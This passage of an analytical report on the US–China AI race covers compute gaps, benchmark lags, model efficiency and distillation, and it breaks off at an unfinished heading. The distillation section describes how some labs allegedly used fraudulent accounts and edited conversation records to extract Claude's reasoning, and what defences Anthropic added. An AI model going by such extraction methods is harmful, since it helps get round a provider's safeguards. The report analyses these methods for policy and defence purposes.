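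The lag in months is also different from the gap in capability. If *g* rises for both countries, the follower reaches the leader's old level sooner, but the leader has also advanced faster and still has *R* times as much effective compute. A six-month lead in a year of rapid progress can therefore be a larger advantage than a twelve-month lead in a slow year.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that both sides grow equally fast. When they don't, the calculation should use the follower's growth rate, because the follower has to grow by a factor of *R*. If China's hardware grew only 1.5-fold a year and its algorithms threefold, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 18 months, and the lag would lengthen every year as the gap widened.

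The right *R* may also be much smaller than the national ratio. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expected the United States to keep about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips through 2027 and China about 15%. *Why America Wins* describes the group's scenario, in which China gathers two-thirds of its chips into a single national project with 10% of the world's compute. American compute stays scattered, and the leading American project has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese one. At *g* = 7.5 this gives a lag of two to four months, close to the group's forecast of three to six. China hasn't centralised its compute nearly that much, since even ByteDance faces a ratio of four to one.

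The two sides may also use different algorithms. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrecy to widen the lead of large investors. The AI Futures Project thinks secrets leak anyway, because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and people can learn a lot about a model by talking to it. At *g* = 12 and a tenfold compute gap, the lag is 11 months with equal algorithms, 14 months if the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient, and 8 months if the follower's are.

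Even when rivals use the same algorithms, the leader in compute can benefit more from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves almost nothing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer limited to small runs could copy such a design exactly and gain very little.

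Followers can also shorten the lag by learning from the leader's finished models without repeating the work that produced them. The formula assumes that developers use their compute well, but OpenAI's record suggests that this assumption can be wrong for years.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for common safety standards, and accepted that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The figures are *log-perplexities* on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began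 producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely continuations, compared with 2.1 at a score of 0.76.

The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68–0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

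Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. According to the pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and quickly scaled up several times with chips it already had.

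Some of the jump may come from how OpenAI measured it. The company changed how its models divide text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the scores may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Broader measures of capability didn't break from their trend in the same way. METR has hypothesized that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December.

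On this evidence, gw's account is more likely than a sevenfold acceleration of AI research as a whole. If it is right, a large stock of chips didn't stop OpenAI's pretraining from stalling, but it let the company recover within months once its researchers had solved the problem. A Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery would have had far fewer chips with which to exploit it.

### AI that improves AI

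*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group treats it as a matter of degree. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and get more out of their chips, but models can't yet build their successors without people. Rhodium Group says the central question is whether models that could do so would give the front-runner a decisive lead, or the effects would arrive gradually.

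Anthropic expects a lead in compute to have a large and early effect. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this feedback strengthens as models do more of the research. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten export controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain commercially from both policies.

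The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion by considering what would limit AI researchers. In its model, near-superintelligent systems, each as productive as the best human researcher, expand the pool of research talent a thousandfold. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because all the researchers must share the same chips for their experiments. The group adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. It concludes that even if China had two to four times America's human talent, the advantage would matter little.

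That conclusion is too strong. If a thousandfold increase in talent makes research 25 times as fast, and smaller increases follow the same proportional relationship, four times the talent would make it almost twice as fast. Parrack estimated about the same gain from 3.5 times the compute. The AI Futures Project's doubt that China has such an advantage at all is better supported, since the United States recruits researchers from all over the world.

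Rhodium Group places Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, on the other side. Huang sees self-improvement as another normal step in AI development, and argues that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips. Nvidia sells chips, so he too had a commercial interest in his view.

Sceptics with less at stake have looked at the timing of recent progress. Many people credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. But the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's later doubling looks much the same, and may simply reflect when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If AI agents were already driving progress,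 one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time by then, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of a second acceleration across the frontier as a whole.

Davidson considers another reason to expect gradual effects, which is that many algorithms may pay off only in larger training runs. If so, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, and AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would improve models more slowly than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks this slows self-improvement only slightly, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

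Whether a compute lead becomes decisive depends heavily on how long discoveries stay secret. In Parrack's case, the American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute and does research 1.9 times as fast. If physical compute grows fourfold a year on both sides and the Chinese laboratory's algorithms improve threefold a year, the American laboratory's algorithms improve about eightfold. Suppose the Chinese laboratory starts 6 months behind. If nothing leaks, the lag grows by about 5 months a year and reaches 16 months after two years, which is within Anthropic's range. If the Chinese laboratory can copy every discovery after six months, the lag settles at about 8 months.

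So Anthropic's forecast depends on tight security as well as more chips. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to improve security, but not enough to stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028, since researchers would resign if their employers confined them to military bases without phones. The group bases its own case for an American victory more on timing. It expects the crucial period to come before China can make enough advanced chips of its own, and accepts that China would be in a strong position if rapid AI self-improvement came only in the 2030s.

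## What the record of model performance shows

By the formula, a tenfold gap in compute should put Chinese models about 14 months behind American ones, but most independent tests show a lag of four to eight months. The lag has risen and fallen since 2023 without clearly following the compute gap, although the American lead in test scores grew sharply in the last weeks of 2026.

### How testers measure a lag in months

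Measuring a lag requires a scale that works for both old and new models. A single test rarely provides one, because old models fail nearly all of it or new models pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into its Capabilities Index using *item response theory*, a method from exam statistics. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each test has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch then finds the capability score for each model that best fits all the results.

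Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14. It separately found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, but the two averages can't be compared to measure a change in the Chinese lag, because they cover different periods and different sets of models.

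The US government runs its own tests. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI uses a simpler version of the same statistics, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

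*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't a disinterested judge. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports similar results for hacking, the only skill it covers. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

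All these estimates could easily be off by a couple of months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. That would put GLM-5.2 about four months of American progress ahead of V4. Yet on seven of the eight tests that both Chinese models took, their scores were within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking challenges, scoring 39% to V4's 32%. CAISI also left out abstract reasoning in July, after V4 had done badly at it in April, and this may account for some of the shorter lag.

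### How a small gap can be many months

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and said the gap had "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A few weeks later, CAISI measured the gap at eight months, and both figures can be right.

Stanford took its figure from a leaderboard on which users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If the top score was around 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and users would have preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Both models can probably answer most people's questions easily, so a large difference on hard problems would hardly affect the votes.

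Percentage differences between such scores also mean very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a gap of 4%. The original GPT-4 came out three years before GPT-5.5 and scored 126, only 20% lower.

Another reason is that easy tests leave little room for a stronger model to score higher. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. By CAISI's overall ratings, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 13 times V4's. At those odds, GPT-5.5 will solve a task 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and 99.7% of the time if V4 solves it 96% of the time. The same difference in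 capability therefore produces a gap of 43 points on the harder task and less than four on the easier one.

Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools.

### Who runs the tests, and when

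Chinese developers report much shorter lags than outside testers do. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and the model's training data may include questions from public tests. Outside testers can prevent both by keeping their tests private.

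A model's scores also depend on how the tester sets it up. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also tested the American models' capabilities with some of their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers got somewhat less from those models than CAISI's scores suggest.

Release dates add more noise, because a country's best score rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level no American model had matched exactly. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so K2.6 was between five and eight months behind.

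The gap in points can change quickly for the same reason. In July 2025 an Alibaba model came within two points of Grok 4, an American model about two weeks older. In December DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven points below Gemini 3 Pro, which was also about two weeks older. The two countries' stocks of chips can't have changed nearly as much in those five months.

Public scores also leave out models that laboratories have finished but not released. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected outsiders got it on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar capability, only in June. A lag measured from the public release would be three and a half months shorter than one measured from the first internal use. Chinese laboratories also hold models back for testing, but scaling01 thinks American safety testing is more thorough and may add about a month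 to the true gap.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, and it made the claim that China had caught up more plausible than ever before. In Moonshot's published results on 35 tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Independent testers also rated K3 highly, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked it third on its index.

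scaling01 looked at what the 35 tests covered. Twenty-four were of vision or of agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. None was a serious test of mathematics, and none covered long documents, hacking or biology. The results therefore supported a claim that K3 was close to the frontier at coding, but not that it was as capable overall.

K3's lag depended heavily on the index used. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 put it at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Early results from Epoch and Moonshot gave K3 a score of about 155.5 on Epoch's scale, which implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 treats Artificial Analysis's index as a guide to everyday usefulness and Epoch's as the better measure of general capability, because Artificial Analysis chooses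 its own weights and at the time gave 58% of the weight to agents and fairly short coding problems.

All of these lags are measured from the date when an American model first reached the follower's present score, so they don't show how long the follower will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch's scale and estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a 90% interval of about nine to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is about twice K3's backward lag because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

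K3 was also far behind the leading American models in hacking tests that British and American government testers ran together, though it did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 brought China's best models closer to America's. On Epoch's scale, K2.6 was about eight points behind the best public American model in April, and K3 was four or five points behind Fable 5 in July. scaling01 suspected that the gap narrowed partly because American laboratories were holding back their strongest models, as the rules for releasing models with dangerous skills were unclear. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra two months later fits that suspicion.

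### From September to December 2026

The performance gap between US and Chinese models still seemed to be closing in early autumn. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It cut the figure to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China's state-owned China Daily reported this as the smallest gap on record.

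The results changed when Artificial Analysis introduced a harder index on 27 October. It raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave complex agent tasks a weight of 55%. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports some of the results. In a test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and V4.1 Flash scored 13%. In a test of realistic software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and V4.1 Flash scored 28%, which was the best result for an open-weight model at the time. The release of V4.1 Flash had earlier cut the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence to 3%.

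By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten. MiniMax-M4, released five days earlier, was the highest at 12th place with 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had been four points behind, but on an easier version of the index, so the two gaps aren't comparable. On the new version, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 in a little over a month and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18.

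Huxiu's writer attributes the gap to the American laboratories' compute and their growing use of AI in research, and to tighter limits on China's access to chips and to the outputs of American models. This may be right, but a few weeks of scores can't establish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November. Chinese laboratories are also improving quickly, and GLM-5.4, released on 2 December, scored ten points more than GLM-5.3. If the gap is still this wide in the spring of 2027, after another round of Chinese releases, that will be much stronger evidence that something has changed.

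### Whether the lag grew with the compute gap

The table collects the lags that testers have measured in months.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
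| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch's scale | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The lag in model performance seems to have held steady or shrunk until July 2026, while the compute gap probably grew. Only the British series on hacking uses the same kind of test throughout, and its estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. This is some evidence against the claim that a growing lead in compute produces a growing lead in models.

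It isn't strong evidence, because the formula predicts only a small effect. With effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, the apparent rise in the American lead since March 2025, from 7.7 to 1 to about 11 to 1, would lengthen the lag by only about two months. CAISI's two estimates for 2026 differ by that much, as do the results of different tests on a single model. New chips also take time to affect capability, because developers must first install them, run experiments and train a model.

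Alvin Graylin draws a much firmer conclusion in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He is a fellow of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He writes that the gap between the two countries' best models was once 12 to 14 months but had shrunk to two or three by the spring of 2026, while Washington kept tightening its controls. He concludes that a country can't preserve a lead in models by denying its rival compute. Like Jensen Huang, he expects the controls to speed up China's chip-making.

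Graylin doesn't explain how he measured the gap. His earlier figure matches the longest lag that Epoch found. His later figure is shorter than any Epoch found, and CAISI measured a gap of eight months at about the same time. The later figure is close to DeepSeek's account of its own model and to an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily that the gap had fallen from two or three years to two or three months. Graylin is probably right that Chinese models have come closer since 2023, but he overstates how close they are.

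Defenders of the controls can answer that Chinese laboratories still had access to American technology under the tighter rules, through smuggled and rented chips. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, adds that Chinese engineers stayed close for a time through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, the record can't show what strict controls would do, because the controls it covers were leaky.

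Graylin replies that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that about half of all AI researchers grew up and studied there, so it is hard to believe that most Chinese progress is copied. He adds that American laboratories also distil each other's models. These are good reasons to think Chinese laboratories could do well without distillation, but they don't show how much it has helped them.

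His argument also needs an estimate of how long the lag would have been without controls. By the same formula, halving the compute gap would shorten the lag by about four months. Controls could therefore have added several months to the lag, even while more efficient methods and knowledge gained from others were helping Chinese models catch up.

### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

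If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, the formula gives a lag of seven months for a compute gap of about 3.2 to 1. The actual gap between leading developers is roughly three times as large.

The mismatch is larger for DeepSeek, whose compute gap of nearly forty to one would mean a lag of about 22 months, while CAISI measured a lag of eight. The forty-to-one ratio is an estimate for December 2026. The gap may have been smaller when DeepSeek was training V4, but only a ratio of about four to one would explain an eight-month lag.

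Some of the difference comes from how testers measure the lag. Adding the three and a half months between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would bring V4's lag to nearly a year. That overstates the lag, because DeepSeek must also have had V4 for some time before releasing it. The forward-looking estimate for Mythos Preview is also closer to the prediction, since the top of its interval of nine to 14 months matches the 14 months that the formula gives for a tenfold gap.

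Neither correction produces a figure close to 22 months. DeepSeek must be getting far more capability out of each chip than the formula assumes, or learning a great deal from laboratories with more chips.

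## How developers with less compute stay close

The lags that testers have measured would require the average top Chinese developer to get about three times as much out of its compute as the formula assumes, and DeepSeek about ten times as much. Efficient design, borrowed research and distillation can each provide part of that gain. American developers can use the same methods, so the methods that help a follower catch up won't necessarily help it get ahead.

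### Fewer parameters, fewer bits and cheaper attention

An ordinary, or *dense*, model uses all its parameters for every *token*, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times as many.

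The true saving is smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably have been more capable. The design doesn't save memory, because the model may use any expert for the next token and the chips have to hold all of them.

Lower-precision arithmetic also saves compute. DeepSeek did most of V3's training calculations with 8-bit numbers when 16-bit was still usual. Halving the length of the numbers can roughly double a chip's speed, but it increases rounding errors, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Developers can repeat this only a few times. Going from 8 bits to 4 may double the speed again on chips that support it, but it leaves little more to cut.

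Developers have also reduced the computation needed for *attention*, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones to find the relevant ones. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that the computation for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. The model also keeps a cache of data about every earlier token, which takes up the chip's memory. In *sparse* attention, a quick first pass scores the earlier text block by block, and the model then does the full calculation only for the most relevant blocks. This helps a great deal with long documents and with agents that run for hours, but hardly at all with short questions.

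### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Days later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one trading day, partly because investors had read that DeepSeek could build a frontier model for less than $6 million.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

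The figure is believable for what it covers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model five months older, took 30.8 million GPU hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3. V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek ran.

The whole programme cost much more than the final run. At the developers Epoch AI studied, final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute spending. If the same was true at DeepSeek, the compute for developing V3 cost between $22 million and $56 million. Buying the 2,048 chips used in the final run would have cost about $50 million at $25,000 each. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at well over $1 billion, though those servers weren't all for V3.

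The low figure is roughly what the final training run would cost a developer that could rent the chips and already knew how to train the model, but working out how to train it costs more than the run itself.

### MiniMax M4 and Huawei's chips

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026 and presented it as a model for a company short of compute. It has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them, or 2.4%, for each token. According to MiniMax, a main constraint was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to a chip's processor, which is scarce in China. Stored at one byte each, M4's parameters alone would fill the memory of about 19 of Huawei's 950DT chips.

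*MiniMax M4 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's technical report, describes how the engineers dealt with the cache. M4 stores 256 numbers per token in each of its 68 layers. At 8 bits per number, a text of a million tokens, the longest M4 accepts, takes up about 17 gigabytes, and eight such texts would fill the memory of a 950DT. M4 therefore keeps most of the cache on solid-state drives, which are much cheaper but slower. For each token, it reads only 128 blocks of 16 earlier tokens, which it picks two layers ahead so that the drives can deliver them while the chip works on the layers in between.

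MiniMax reports that at 100 tokens a second per user, its M4 model on Huawei's 950DT gets through three times as much work as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's computing speed. Because both the models and the chips differ, the result is better evidence for M4's design than for Huawei's hardware. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300 too. The advantage also depends on the speed each user needs. Above about 130 tokens a second, M4 on the 950DT gets through less work than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 do on the GB300.

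MiniMax credits its new attention method with a 4.48-fold gain in reading text and an eightfold gain in writing it, but Park points out that these figures apply only to the attention calculation, not to the whole model. In training, the gain was about fourfold in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and only 1.5-fold in the backward pass, when it learns from its errors. Outsiders can't reproduce any of the efficiency figures until MiniMax publishes the model's weights. The company plans to publish them after safety evaluations that it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

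In MiniMax's own comparison, M4 was the best open-weight model on 27 of 30 tests, but it scored 44 on SWE-Marathon, a software test, against 73 for Claude Fable 5.2. Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, for the state-run Global Times, that the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Yan also claimed a 55-fold gain in "overall efficiency" in two months, though that term could mean many things.

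In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?* (2026), the economist Dean Baker takes MiniMax's M4 as a sign that losing more Nvidia chips may not seriously hamper China's ability to produce good AI, though he expects some slowdown. But M4's published results on Huawei chips are for running the model, which is easier than training it. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs found numerical patterns in the weights of an earlier MiniMax model that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that MiniMax trained that model on them.

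China Telecom provides better support for Baker. It trained a model entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to media reports that Chi and Xu cite. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as M4. Chinese chips can evidently train a large model, but this doesn't show that they can train one at the frontier.

### Learning from published work

Much of M4's design comes from other people's research. Google researchers published an early large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, and in 2019 a Google researcher described a way for multiple attention heads to share one set of cached data, as they do in M4. Z.ai's GLM models use a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek published. In June 2026 MiniMax published its own earlier version of sparse attention, along with a way to convert an existing model to it without training from scratch.

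A developer that borrows methods from others doesn't have to repeat their failed experiments. If final training runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research compute, a follower that could skip every experiment would need only that fraction of the leader's compute. Nobody can skip them all, because papers leave out details and a method that works for one laboratory may fail with another's data or chips. But a follower that avoided half the experiments could get 1.6 to 1.8 times as much out of its compute, which would be a good part of the threefold gain the average Chinese developer needs.

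Open-weight models save more work than papers do, because other developers can study a finished model, adapt it or use it to produce training data. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that AI leads disappear within months because capabilities spread quickly as software. The paper cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps like these can hide a lag of many months, as the Stanford figure for 2026 did. Abiri is right that a capability rarely stays exclusive for long, but American laboratories have kept producing new ones.

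A follower also can't borrow most of the leading American laboratories' recent methods, or the weights of their best models, because the laboratories keep them private. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a Chinese laboratory that studies them is learning from developers who are also behind.

Publication helps American developers too. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per query, a design similar to the one DeepSeek used in V3.

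### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the developer has access only to the teacher's answers, the student learns how the teacher breaks a problem into steps, which approach it tries first and when it checks its work. Without a teacher, the developer would have to produce this behaviour by reinforcement learning, which involves huge numbers of failed attempts.

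DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 contains a good public test of how much compute developers can save by training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to generate. One of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, scored 73% on a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it scored 47%.

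The paper's results also show that distillation can't fully make up for a weak base model. Trained on the same examples, a student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 29% and one with 7 billion reached 56%. R1 scored 80%, and none of its students matched it. Building a strong base model still takes a large pretraining run. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the existing limits of intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

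Developers routinely distil their own models without objection, but distilling a rival's model against its terms of use is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In May, Anthropic called the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and named it as one of the main reasons Chinese models stay close. OpenAI and Google, which like Anthropic compete with the accused companies, have also condemned it. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt.

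When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied earlier accusations that it had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It said that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. These statements don't address the 2026 allegations, which concern Claude and later models.

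Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model learned. Sixteen million exchanges are enough to matter, since DeepSeek got large gains from 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's results are the hardest of any laboratory's to explain from its compute, but its alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used in its own experiment. It may also have distilled other companies' models, or used Claude in ways Anthropic didn't detect. Judging by the published figures, though, distillation from Claude explains little of DeepSeek's success and may explain more of MiniMax's.

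### The crackdown of 2026

The American response to distillation has come mostly from the laboratories. The White House science office issued a memo on it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. But by mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

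That month Anthropic announced new defences. It stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had helped some extract Claude's reasoning, and kept older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It added a detection system that it said had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It also cut suspected distillers' usage limits, banned accounts, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic estimated that these measures reduced extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%. It accepted that it would lose revenue and might disrupt some legitimate customers. It urged other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

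There is some evidence that the defences work. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next large model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, Z.ai had been relying on distillation to a significant extent. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, however, and the claim rests on that one source. New American limits on rented chips also threaten to delay GLM-5.5 further, which will make it hard to separate the two effects.

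Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger. A laboratory that loses access to a teacher model can still make progress through better design, though perhaps more slowly.

### Whether a follower can pass the leader

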